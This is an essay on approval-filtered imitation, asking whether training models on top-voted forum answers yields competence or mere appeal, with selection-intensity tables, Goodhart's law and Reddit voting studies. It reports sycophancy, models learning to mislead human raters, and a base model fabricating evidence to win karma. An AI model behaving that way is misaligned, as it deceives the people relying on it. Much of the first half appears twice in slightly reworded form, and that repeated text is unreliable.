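# Does imitating the most upvoted human work make AI more persuasive or more competent?

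## The proposal to imitate only well-received human work, and the objection to it

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to do what a demonstrator did in the same situation. The demonstrator can be a person or another model. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, the situation is the text so far and the behaviour to copy is the next word.

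Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, describe the training of a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The network receives a context from the historical record and assigns a probability to each possible action. The training procedure then shifts the numbers a little, so that the action the human really took becomes more probable. After many such steps, developers can give the network a context that nobody recorded, and it will produce something a person would plausibly have done. Engineers use the method more often than they use its name. Object recognisers copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?*

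Copying people seems to limit a model to their level. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and expects superhuman results from imitation to come mostly from doing the same things faster and with fewer lapses. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that imitation has many of the safety benefits of the scheme it favours, but finds no reason to think that a pure imitator would generalise beyond the ability of the people it copies. Most people are not very good at most things, so a model that copies everyone who has answered a programming question will copy many bad answers.

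The obvious remedy is approval-filtered imitation, which means training a model to reproduce only the outputs with the highest approval signal. An approval signal is any audience reaction used as a score, such as upvotes, likes, a thumbs-up, or an award for changing a reader's mind. The filter keeps the top fraction q of outputs, so q = 0.01 keeps the top 1%.

Let p(y | x) be the probability that a person who answers question x writes answer y. A plain imitator is trained to reproduce p. If the filter keeps a fraction q of the answers to each question, the filtered imitator is trained to give each kept answer probability p(y | x)/q and every other answer probability zero. With q = 0.01, each kept answer becomes a hundred times as likely, but an exact imitator still writes only answers that people could have written.

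*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) develops the same idea for agents that learn from a fixed log of past actions. The algorithm estimates how valuable each action was, drops those below a chosen quantile and imitates the rest. These values estimate success at the task. Approval-filtered imitation uses an audience's reaction instead, and most of the argument is about this substitution.

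Developers already filter training data by votes, but with low thresholds. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and kept only links with at least three karma, Reddit's net vote count. They took the score as a sign that readers had found a page interesting, educational or funny. *Dolma* (2024), an open collection of three trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), leaves out Reddit comments with fewer than three votes, partly because low scores are more common deep inside a thread and on material that starts heated exchanges. A threshold of three votes removes rubbish but is much looser than keeping only the top 1%, so the good performance of models trained on such collections is little evidence of how well the stricter filter would work.

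### Three procedures on one question-and-answer site

On Stack Exchange, a network of forums where readers vote on answers, someone might ask how to delete duplicate rows from a database table and get four replies. Anyone can check whether a reply works, regardless of its votes, by running the command on a test table and seeing whether it removes the duplicates and nothing else. This tests competence, which means being right or getting the task done by a standard that does not depend on the audience's reaction.

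*Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) reports that, in the Stack Exchange data behind its scoring models, a sample of 97,646 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow had an average of 3.8 answers each. Keeping only the top answer to each question therefore keeps roughly one answer in four, which is a mild filter. The answers averaged 9.5 upvotes with a standard deviation of 61.6, so a small number of them must have received very large totals. To select the top 1%, a developer has to rank answers to different questions against each other, and the vote count then also reflects how many people had the question.

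**Supervised fine-tuning** trains an existing model further to predict chosen example texts, which is imitation in its plain form. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes the examples as correct responses, often written by people. On the example site, the developer treats the top-voted answer to each question as the correct one and trains the model to predict it word by word. Votes determine which answers are included, but the model doesn't see the scores or the reasons an answer won. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, notes that such training is still imitation even when paid raters write the examples to order, with more weight on copying those raters.

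A **reward model** learns to predict how an audience will score an output. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) trained one, called a "preference model", on 5.8 million pairs of texts from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit. Each pair has a better-ranked and a worse-ranked text, and the model learns to give the better-ranked one the higher score. A reward model is useful because it can grade a reply to the duplicate-rows question before any reader has seen it.

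**Best-of-n selection** means generating n candidate outputs and keeping the one that scores highest. For example, the fine-tuned model writes 100 replies about duplicate rows, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This is about as selective as a filter with q = 0.01. But here a model writes the candidates, and the reward model predicts how people would vote instead of using their actual votes, so a reply can win because the reward model overestimates how well voters would receive it.

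The choice of judge matters a good deal. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which studies the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, compares two judges in best-of-n sampling. One was the ordinary preference model used in training Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2, and the other was the same model given a prompt in which the user explicitly asked for truthful responses. The ordinary judge picked less truthful answers than the prompted one. Optimising harder against the ordinary judge increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others.

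The proposal in its pure form includes only the fine-tuning step. A developer could go further by collecting votes on the model's own answers, training it on the answers that get the most votes, and repeating the process. Evidence about copying approved human work once does not necessarily apply to this repeated selection for approval. Today's leading systems also go beyond pure imitation. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe them as reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn a higher score, with a penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive model.

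### What the proposal promises

The strongest brief case for the proposal has three parts. People wrote every example, so the model's outputs stay within what people already do. The filter has removed most of the bad examples, so the model makes fewer errors than people do. Training only teaches the model to match text and never rewards it for bringing something about in the world, so it gives the model no open-ended goal to pursue by whatever means work. Cohen and Hutter argue that even very advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction.

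The proposal offers modestly superhuman ability, where "superhuman" means better than the human demonstrators. A model that always writes like the site's best answers easily beats the average contributor. It might also cover more subjects than the best single contributor, since no one person wrote all the best answers. But the filter itself doesn't make the model better at databases than the site's best database expert.

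All this depends on the filter finding the competent work. Cohen and Hutter, while rebutting a different argument, write that people in general cannot recognise which actions are optimally planned, so it is unclear how anyone could assemble a dataset of only such actions. Recognising merely good answers is easier, and readers of a programming forum can often do it. When they cannot, filtering by their votes will not identify the good answers.

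### The objection

The score comes from an audience, so the model learns what audiences approve of. A reply about duplicate rows may win votes because it works, but also because it sounds confident, has a tidy layout, or agrees with readers about their favourite database. Appeal means the features of an output that win approval whether or not the output is right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) distinguishes correctness, the ratings that humans give, and the reward used in training, which are easy to confuse. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against such a reward. On the example site, the three correspond to whether the command works, how many votes the reply gets, and how many votes the reward model predicts. Filtered fine-tuning uses no trained reward, which removes one source of error but leaves the gap between votes and correctness.

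The closest thing to direct evidence of the problem comes from *Virtual Comments*, Gwern Branwen's essay about using language models to give authors feedback on drafts for the forum LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who works on the forum, had shown Branwen what a base model (one with no chatbot training) produced when asked for comments with high karma. High-scoring comments there often contain strong evidence, such as personal experience or citations, so the model fabricated some. Branwen illustrates this with a simulated comment whose author claims to have tried the idea over a hundred times without success, which would be very valuable and deserve its votes if it were true.

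This is an anecdote, with no count of how often the model invented things, and the model was asked for high scores rather than trained only on high-scoring work. The mechanism still looks general, because a model can imitate a report of an experiment without having done the experiment. The imitation went wrong even though LessWrong readers were rewarding something sensible rather than flattery.

No single text seems to have introduced the whole objection. Its parts appear across about a decade of writing on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano thought that the sensible response for a system that cannot match human behaviour exactly was to fall back on maximisation, for instance of a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. This brings an audience's score back into a scheme that was meant to avoid one.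 A companion post, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, recommends imitation for very powerful reasoners and an alternative for reasoners too weak to "fool" the user. In 2019 contributors to the LessWrong thread *Just Imitate Humans?* debated whether imitating people could be a safe route to advanced AI, and worried mostly about imperfect copies and the failings of humans themselves. By 2023 Cunningham was asking directly whether models that imitate people would come to write superhumanly persuasive prose.

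Put together, the objection makes three claims, and someone could accept one while rejecting the next:

- (a) The filter selects appeal more strongly than competence.
- (b) The model reproduces that appeal and goes beyond its human sources.
- (c) Competence does not keep pace.

Claim (a) is about human writing, so a researcher can test it without training a model. The test needs to measure appeal and correctness on a common scale, and the spread among ordinary answers can provide one. If, to use invented numbers, top-voted answers were two standard deviations above the average in appeal and half a standard deviation above it in correctness, the filter would select more strongly for appeal than for correctness. The claim can therefore be true even if popular answers are more correct than average.

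Claim (b) says that a model would go beyond its human sources. Imitation generally limits a model to the level of the people it copies, but a known exception is that the model can be more consistent than they are. This applies to charm as much as to accuracy. No contributor is at their most charming in every reply, but a model trained only on well-received replies might be.

Whether competence lags, claim (c), is the part I would expect a defender of the proposal to fight hardest.

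## The proposal to imitate only well-received human work, and the objection to it

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to do what a demonstrator did in the same situation. The demonstrator can be a person or another model. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, the situation is the text so far and the behaviour to copy is the next word.

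Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, describe the training of a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The network receives a context from the historical record and assigns a probability to each possible action. The training procedure then shifts the numbers a little, so that the action the human really took becomes more probable. After many such steps, developers can give the network a context that nobody recorded, and it will produce something a person would plausibly have done. Engineers use the method more often than they use its name. Object recognisers copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?*

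Copying people seems to limit a model to their level of ability. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and expects superhuman results from imitation to come mostly from doing the same things faster and with fewer lapses. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that imitation has many of the safety benefits of the approach it favours, but finds no reason to think that a pure imitator would generalise beyond the ability of the people it copies. Most people are also not very good at most things, so a model that copies everyone who has answered a programming question will copy many bad answers.

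The obvious remedy is approval-filtered imitation, which means training a model to reproduce only the outputs with the highest approval signal. An approval signal is any audience reaction used as a score, such as upvotes, likes, a thumbs-up, or an award for changing a reader's mind. The top fraction q is the share of outputs that the filter keeps, so q = 0.01 keeps the top 1%.

Let p(y | x) be the probability that a person who answers question x writes answer y. A plain imitator is trained to reproduce p. Suppose the filter keeps a fraction q of the answers to each question. The filtered imitator's target is then p(y | x)/q for every answer that is kept and zero for the rest. If q = 0.01, each kept answer becomes 100 times as likely, but an exact imitator still writes only answers that people might have written.

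*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) develops the same idea for agents that learn from a fixed log of past actions. The algorithm estimates how valuable each action was for succeeding at the task, drops those below a chosen quantile and imitates the rest. Approval-filtered imitation uses an audience's reaction instead of an estimate of task success, and most of the argument is about this difference.

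Developers already filter training data by votes, but with low thresholds. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least three karma, Reddit's net vote count. They took the score as a sign that readers had found a page interesting, educational or just funny. *Dolma* (2024), an open collection of three trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), leaves out Reddit comments with fewer than three votes, partly because low scores are more common deep inside a thread and on material that starts heated exchanges. A threshold of three votes removes rubbish but is much less strict than keeping only the top 1%, so the good performance of models trained on such collections is weak evidence about the stricter filter.

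### Three procedures on one question-and-answer site

On Stack Exchange, a network of forums where readers vote on answers, someone might ask how to delete duplicate rows from a database table and get four replies. Anyone can check a reply without looking at the votes, by running the command on a test table and seeing whether it removes all the duplicates and nothing else. This tests competence, which means being right or getting the task done by a standard that does not depend on the audience's reaction.

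*Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) describes the Stack Exchange data behind its scoring models. A sample of 97,646 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow averaged 3.8 answers each, so keeping only the top answer to each question is a mild filter that keeps roughly one answer in four. The answers averaged 9.5 upvotes with a standard deviation of 61.6, so a small number of them must have received very high totals. To select the top 1%, a developer has to rank answers to different questions against each other, and their vote counts also reflect how many people had each question.

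Supervised fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model to predict chosen example texts, is plain imitation. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes the examples as correct responses, often written by people. On the example site, the developer treats the top-voted answer to each question as the correct one and trains the model to predict it word by word. The votes only determine which texts are included, so the model gets the winning answer but not its score or the reason it won. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, notes that such training is still imitation even when paid raters write the examples, and that it just puts more weight on copying those raters.

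A reward model learns to predict how an audience will score an output. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit to train reward models, which it called "preference models". Each pair has a better-ranked and a worse-ranked text, and the model is trained to give the better-ranked one the higher score. It can then grade a reply to the duplicate-rows question before any reader has seen it.

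Best-of-n selection means generating n candidate outputs and keeping the one that scores highest. For example, the fine-tuned model writes 100 replies about duplicate rows, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. This is about as selective as a filter with q = 0.01. But the candidates now come from a model, and the scores are predictions of how people would vote instead of actual votes, so a reply can win because the reward model overestim ​ates how well voters would receive it.

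The choice of judge affects how truthful the selected answers are. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which studies chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, compared two judges in a best-of-n test, where the judge picks the best of several answers. One was the ordinary preference model behind Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2, and the other was the same model given a prompt in which the user explicitly asked for truthful responses. The ordinary judge picked less truthful answers. Optimising harder against it increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others.

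Only the fine-tuning step belongs to the proposal in its pure form. A developer could also collect votes on the model's own answers, train on the winners and repeat. Repeatedly selecting for approval is a different process from copying approved human work once, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other. Today's leading systems also go beyond pure imitation. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe them as reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn a higher score, with a penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive model.

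### What the proposal promises

The strongest case for the proposal has three parts. First, people wrote every example, so the model's outputs stay within what people already do. Second, the filter has removed most of the bad examples, so the model makes fewer errors than people do. Third, the training consists only of matching text and never rewards the model for bringing something about in the world, so it gives the model no open-ended goal to pursue by whatever means work. Cohen and Hutter argue that even very advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction.

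Imitating only the best-received answers would make a model modestly superhuman, in the sense of being better than the site's contributors, but how much better depends on whether it is compared with the average contributor or the best one. A model that always writes like the site's best answers easily beats the average contributor. It might also answer well on more subjects than the best single contributor, since no one person wrote all the best answers. But the filter itself doesn't make the model better at databases than the site's best database expert.

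All this depends on the filter finding the competent work. While rebutting a different argument, Cohen and Hutter write that people in general cannot recognise which actions are optimally planned, so it is unclear how anyone could assemble a dataset of only such actions. Picking merely good answers is easier, and readers of a programming forum can often do it. Where they cannot, a filter based on their votes will not reliably find the good answers either.

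### The objection

The score comes from an audience, so the model learns what audiences approve of. A reply about duplicate rows may win votes because it works, or because it sounds confident, has a tidy layout, or confirms readers' good opinion of their favourite database. Appeal means the features of an output that win approval whether or not the output is right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) distinguishes between correctness, human ratings, and the reward used in training. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model is trained to increase such a reward. On the example site, the three quantities are whether the command works, how many votes the reply gets, and how many votes the reward model predicts. Fine-tuning on real votes removes one source of error because it needs no reward model, but it leaves the gap between votes and correctness.

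The closest thing to direct evidence of the problem comes from *Virtual Comments*, an essay by Gwern Branwen about using language models to give authors feedback on drafts for the forum LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, had shown Branwen what a base model (one with no chatbot training) wrote when asked for high-karma comments. High-scoring comments there often contain strong evidence, such as personal experience or citations, so the model made some up. Branwen illustrates this with a simulated comment whose supposed author claims to have tried the idea over a hundred times without success. If true, that comment would be very valuable and deserve its votes.

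This is an anecdote, with no count of how often the model invented things, and the push towards high scores came from the prompt rather than from training on high-scoring writing. Still, the mechanism looks general, because a model can copy the sentence that reports an experiment without having done the experiment. The imitation also went wrong without any flattery involved, even though LessWrong readers were rewarding something sensible.

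Parts of the objection appear across about a decade of writing on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, but no single founding text seems to set out the whole. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considered a system that cannot match human behaviour exactly. He thought it sensible to fall back on maximisation, for instance of a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour, though he also wanted to find a way to repair imitation without maximising anything. A companion post, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, recommends imitation for very powerful reasoners and an alternative for reasoners too weak to "fool" the user. In 2019 contributors to the LessWrong thread *Just Imitate Humans?* debated whether imitating people could be a safe route to advanced AI, and much of their worry was about imperfect copies. By 2023 Cunningham was explicitly asking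 whether models that imitate people would come to write superhumanly persuasive prose.

Put together, the objection comes to three claims, and someone could accept one while rejecting the next:

- (a) The filter selects appeal more strongly than competence.
- (b) The model reproduces that appeal and goes beyond its human sources.
- (c) Competence does not keep pace.

Claim (a) is about human writing, so a researcher can test it without training anything. The test must put appeal and correctness on a common scale, and the spread among ordinary answers can provide one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that top-voted answers are two standard deviations above average in appeal and half a standard deviation above average in correctness. Claim (a) would then hold, because the filter selects more strongly for appeal than for correctness, even though it improves both.

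Imitation generally limits a model to the level of its human sources. A known exception is that an imitator can be more consistent than the people it copies, so it could go beyond them, as claim (b) says. This applies to charm as much as to accuracy. No contributor is at their most charming in every reply, but a model trained only on the most upvoted replies might be.

A defender of the proposal has most reason to dispute claim (c), that competence lags behind persuasiveness. The claim rests on the fact that a model can copy an answer's confidence and layout from the text, which usually leaves out the testing that made the answer right. The defender can reply that a model that predicts correct answers to new questions must have learned something about what makes them correct, and that wrong answers on a programming forum tend to draw complaints. If competence did keep up, the model would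 be both persuasive and right, which is much less worrying.

Audience ratings cannot establish whether a model has become more competent or only more persuasive. Cunningham cites an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues in which people preferred the summaries of a model trained on human evaluations to human-written ones 70% of the time. The model was superhuman at winning approval, at least compared with ordinary summary writers, but the result doesn't show to what extent its summaries were better. Cunningham adds that the human writers apparently had no incentive to meet the raters' standards.

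### Appeal and persuasion

Persuasion means changing what people believe or choose. Researchers measure it by comparing people before and after they read something, or by comparing readers with a control group that did not read it. An upvote involves no such comparison, so a text can be popular without persuading anyone. Most of the people who upvoted the reply about duplicate rows had no opinion on the subject to change, and readers on a political forum may well upvote what they already thought.

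Some approval signals are closer to measuring persuasion than others. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for people who want to hear the case against their own opinions, users award a "delta" to replies that changed their view. Deltas are public self-reports with no control group, and a few may be awarded for politeness or good phrasing. But a model that learned from delta-winning replies would be copying text that users said had changed their minds, whereas a model that learned from top-voted answers about databases would be copying text that readers liked. Showing that the second model was also unusually persuasive would require separately measuring its effect on people's beliefs.

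## What selecting by upvotes rewards

How far a filter favours appeal over competence depends on how closely each of them tracks the score, and a small model makes this exact. Suppose the score of an answer is

score = a × competence + b × appeal + noise

The noise covers everything else that affects the vote count, such as the hour of posting or a link from a popular site. Competence, appeal and the score are all measured in standard deviations from their averages, so 1 means one standard deviation above average. If competence and appeal are unrelated, a is the correlation of competence with the score, and b is that of appeal with the score.

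A developer now keeps the top fraction q. Breeders select their best animals in the same way, and they call the chosen group's average score, in standard deviations above the mean, the selection intensity. If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the selection intensity is the curve's height at the cut-off divided by q (University of Washington lecture slides, 2020). For the top 1%, the cut-off is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the curve's height there is 0.0267, so the selection intensity is about 2.67.

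Only part of this advantage in votes carries over to competence. With a correlation of 0.3, an answer one standard deviation above average in votes is, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average in competence. So

average gain in a trait = correlation of the trait with the score × selection intensity

The table below takes its intensities from Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix* and uses invented correlations of 0.3 for competence and 0.6 for appeal.

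| Share kept | Selection intensity | Gain in competence | Gain in appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.798 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Top 10% | 1.755 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| Top 1% | 2.665 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.367 | 1.01 | 2.02 |

On these numbers, the average answer in the top 1% is at the 79th percentile for competence and the 95th for appeal. That is a real improvement in competence, but it requires discarding 99% of the answers. A developer who could test competence directly would get the same gain of 0.80 standard deviations by keeping the more competent half. Going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% discards nine-tenths of the remaining data and adds only 0.2 standard deviations of competence. The ratio of appeal to competence is two to one in every row, so in this model a stricter filter doesn't shift the balance further toward appeal.

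### When appeal comes at the expense of competence

Competence and appeal may not be independent. A careful writer lists the exceptions, which makes the answer longer and duller, while a careless one can promise that a single command will always work. Let r be the correlation between competence and appeal across all answers, and keep the weights a and b as before. The correlation between competence and the score is then a + b × r. The second term is there because appeal varies with competence and voters respond to appeal.

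With a = 0.3, b = 0.6 and r = −0.5, the sum is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. The filter no longer raises competence, however strict it is, but the top 1% is still 1.20 standard deviations more appealing than average. At r = −0.7 the correlation is −0.12, and the top 1% is 0.32 standard deviations *less* competent than the average answer. Voters then select against competence, even though they prefer the more competent of two equally appealing answers.

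If people who know a subject also tend to explain it well, r is positive. At r = 0.5, the top 1% is 1.60 standard deviations more competent than average and 2.00 more appealing, which a developer would probably be happy with.

Claim (a), that the filter selects appeal more strongly than competence, is true in all of these cases. The difference between the two correlations is (b − a) × (1 − r), so the claim holds whenever b is larger than a, whatever the value of r. But r determines whether competence rises or falls, which matters more to a developer. Researchers could measure all of this using a sample of answers with vote counts, an independent test of correctness, and ratings of tone and layout from people who cannot see the votes.

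### Goodhart's law and strict filters

Selecting work by upvotes is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the best-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

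*Embedded Agency* (2019), following Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), lists four mechanisms that can produce this effect: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart happens whenever the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly. In the table, it is the gap between 2.67 standard deviations of votes and 0.80 of competence. It makes the result disappointing but not harmful, and anyone who knows the correlation can allow for it.

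In the normal model, a stricter filter always yields more competence as long as the correlation is positive. This can fail when the noise, or luck, has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains why. Under a normal distribution, a value at least four standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above it. Because extreme luck is so rare, an answer with a very high score usually has both some luck and some quality. With heavy tails, extreme luck is not much rarer than moderate luck. If luck has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the very highest scores come almost entirely from luck.

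As the filter tightens, the average quality of the answers it keeps then rises, peaks, and falls back towards the average of unselected answers. It cannot fall below that average if luck and quality are independent. A commenter on the post objected that ending up where you started is not a catastrophe, but a developer would have discarded nearly all the data for no gain in competence.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate how strictly one can select on a measure that equals the goal plus an independent error before selection becomes harmful. When the goal has a maximum value and the errors follow a power law (a heavy-tailed distribution), they suggest keeping at least a share of √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. Even at ρ = 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The formula is for very accurate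 measures, and at ρ = 0.3 it gives a share above 100%, so it can't be used to set a filter on votes. The result is also sensitive to its assumptions. In another of their examples, where the goal also had a fairly heavy tail, strict selection became harmful only at around one item in four million.

Vote counts look heavy-tailed, since a few Stack Overflow answers receive very high totals. This alone doesn't show that strict filtering backfires, because a filter uses only the ranking. Replacing each count with its logarithm would leave the ranking unchanged, so if the logarithms fit the normal model, the gains in the table still apply. Strict filtering could backfire if luck has a heavier tail than competence on the scale where the two add up, for instance because a few pages get a million visitors. Ranking answers only against others to the same question removes much of that luck, but makes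 the filter much milder.

Commenters on Thomas and Kwa's post most criticised the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. Dropping it can make the outcome better or worse. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) let the two correlate and prove that, for normal variables, the goal keeps rising under selection if it varies more than the error. Votes may well fail this condition. In the worked example, competence directly accounts for only 9% of the variance in the score, and their formula also gives zero gain in competence at r = −0.5.

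Thomas and Kwa's post also includes an example where the errors are large for middling items and zero for very good or very bad ones. However strict the selection, the average quality of the selected items never gets past one standard deviation above the mean. On a forum, this would mean that middling answers sometimes go viral while excellent ones get exactly the votes they deserve, so middling answers fill the top of the ranking. Making votes more accurate for the best answers can therefore make a strict filter worse.

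Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because selection moves into a range where the usual relationship between votes and reliability no longer holds. An answer with fifty votes may be more reliable than one with five, while many of those with five thousand are jokes that people shared elsewhere. Measuring the correlation among ordinary answers would not reveal this. A sensible precaution is to test a sample of the answers that the filter keeps.

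### What Reddit voters reward

In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied which kinds of writing win votes, using 11 million Reddit posts from 100 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) between May and September 2020. They counted a post as highly upvoted if its score was in the top quarter for its subreddit that month, and compared it with posts from the bottom half in the same subreddit on the same day. The comparison included about 813,000 posts.

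The study is quasi-experimental because the researchers couldn't randomly assign writing styles to people. They grouped posts by people with similar records, such as past scores, posting rates and account ages. Within those groups, they estimated how each feature of the text changed the odds of a high score, controlling for the day and hour. The estimates are causal only if nothing unmeasured affected both the writing and the votes. When the researchers split the five months into two periods and repeated the analysis on each, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.76.

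Each odds ratio in the table below is for a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature. The last column applies the ratio to a post that would otherwise have a 25% chance of a high score.

| Feature of the post | Odds ratio | Chance of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Invites broad discussion rather than asking for specific help | 1.43 | 32.3% |
| Readability | 1.40 | 31.8% |
| Adverbs such as "very" and "really" | 1.05 | 25.9% |
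| Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" | 0.97 | 24.4% |
| Toxicity | 0.95 | 24.1% |
| Conjunctions | 0.92 | 23.5% |
| Share of sentences that are questions | 0.71 | 19.1% |

Much of what upvotes reward is good writing. Voters preferred posts that were easy to read, and they marked down hostility and long chains of connected clauses. They also slightly favoured numbers and explicit comparisons. A model that learned these habits would be more useful to readers, even though none of the habits makes a statement true.

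The penalty for tentative language is more worrying, because answers often need a hedge to be accurate ("this works unless two rows have the same timestamp"). But tentative language reduces the odds by only 3%, while readability increases them by 40%. On this evidence, filtering by votes would remove a lot of bad prose but only a few hedges.

The largest effects concern the type of post rather than its quality. Goyal and colleagues point out that someone who needs technical help may have to write the kind of post that scores badly. A filter that ranked all posts together would therefore change what the model writes about, as well as how well it writes. They also treat upvotes as a sign of approval, not a guarantee of accuracy, and they had no measure of accuracy to compare them with, so the study is evidence about what readers approve of but not about whether it is accurate.

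It also suggests the noise is large. Given one high-scoring and one low-scoring post, a model using all the text features picked the high-scoring one 65% of the time across Reddit, compared with 50% for guessing. Separate models for each subreddit averaged 73%.

Voters' preferences differ somewhat for comments, which are closer than posts to the answers a chatbot gives. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) collected 14.68 million comments from threads that Reddit's AI search tool had retrieved for advice questions. Voters favoured formal language and disfavoured positive emotion, although positive emotion had slightly helped posts. Toxic comments did very slightly better than others, whereas toxic posts had done worse. Comments about personal experience did worse than others, even though first-hand experience is often the best evidence an adviser has. So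 a developer can't assume that a style that wins votes in one setting will win them in another.

Voters also reward agreement. In a survey on topics such as abortion and military spending, reported in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), Reddit users said they were likely to upvote 83.0% of the viewpoints they shared and a smaller majority, 65.4%, of those they did not. The true gap could be larger, because these figures are based on what users said they would do.

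### How much competence the votes carry

Programming forums offer some imperfect evidence about what upvotes reward. *Using digital traces to analyze software work* (2025) reports that Stack Overflow users with more expertise in a skill get more upvotes when they answer questions about it. The analysis uses only the first answer to each question, because later contributors can see existing answers before deciding whether to post. It infers expertise from how many questions about a skill a user has answered, which measures experience but not whether the answers were right.

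Another possible measure of competence is whether the asker accepted the answer, since the asker may have tried it. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) found that acceptance and vote score correlate at only 0.1 to 0.2 on Stack Exchange. If acceptance were a perfect test of competence, a correlation of 0.15 would make the top 1% of answers by votes only 0.4 standard deviations more competent than average. Acceptance is far from a perfect test, because askers seemed to rely on shortcuts such as the order of answers on the page, more so than voters did. The study suggests that votes may be the better standard. Voters also tended to upvote an answer after the asker had accepted it, which raises the correlation for reasons unrelated to quality.

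Earlier answers also tend to score higher. Across 59,398 Stack Overflow answers, *Understanding Usefulness in Developer Explanations on Stack Overflow* (2026) found a correlation of −0.50 between an answer's delay and its relative usefulness score. This was the strongest relationship in the study, though code, links, length and the author's reputation also helped. Some quick answers come from experts, but to the extent that earliness is luck, it weakens the correlations of both competence and appeal with the score. Selecting by upvotes then yields less of each without changing the balance between them.

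Part of what voters reward is also hard to measure because nobody can put it into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, including votes on programming answers and on jokes. A model trained directly on the texts predicted the judgments better in every field than computer programs and written criteria did. Its advantage was larger for community votes than for decisions by gatekeepers or selections by experts. What the programs and criteria missed could be appeal or competence, and in an elegant proof it may be both. A researcher who measures appeal by counting hedges and adverbs will miss some of what wins votes.

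### Confidence against accuracy

In *Pundits*, Smith and Wooten (2013) compared confidence and accuracy directly, using sports predictions on Twitter. They chose sport because they could check each prediction against the game's result. Starting a week before the 2012 baseball playoffs, they collected over a billion tweets that mentioned the teams and extracted 1.6 million predictions. A tweet saying that one team would "destroy" another counted as confident, while one saying that it would "beat" the other did not. They then estimated how confidence and accuracy related to the number of followers, controlling for factors such as account age and tweet frequency.

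Among professional pundits, predicting every game correctly was associated with 3.5% more popularity, and being confident every time with almost 17% more. For amateurs, the figures were 7% and almost 20%. No network or newspaper selects the amateurs, so if they also gain from confidence, the demand for it comes from the audience and not only from editors.

The gap between confidence and accuracy is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. The best-known accounts made only a few dozen predictions each; ESPN made 27 and got 41% of them right. With 30 predictions that are close to coin flips, chance moves a pundit's success rate by about nine percentage points, which may well be more than the real differences in skill. Many of the followers must also have arrived before the playoffs began, so they could not have been responding to those results. Confident wording is more of a habit, so a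 few weeks of tweets measure it better than they measure accuracy. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that confident people attract larger audiences, but it provides little evidence about how audiences would treat a pundit who had been visibly right for several seasons.

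## What a model learns from popular text

A vote filter determines which texts a model trains on, but the training affects how much of their tone and how much of their substance the model picks up.

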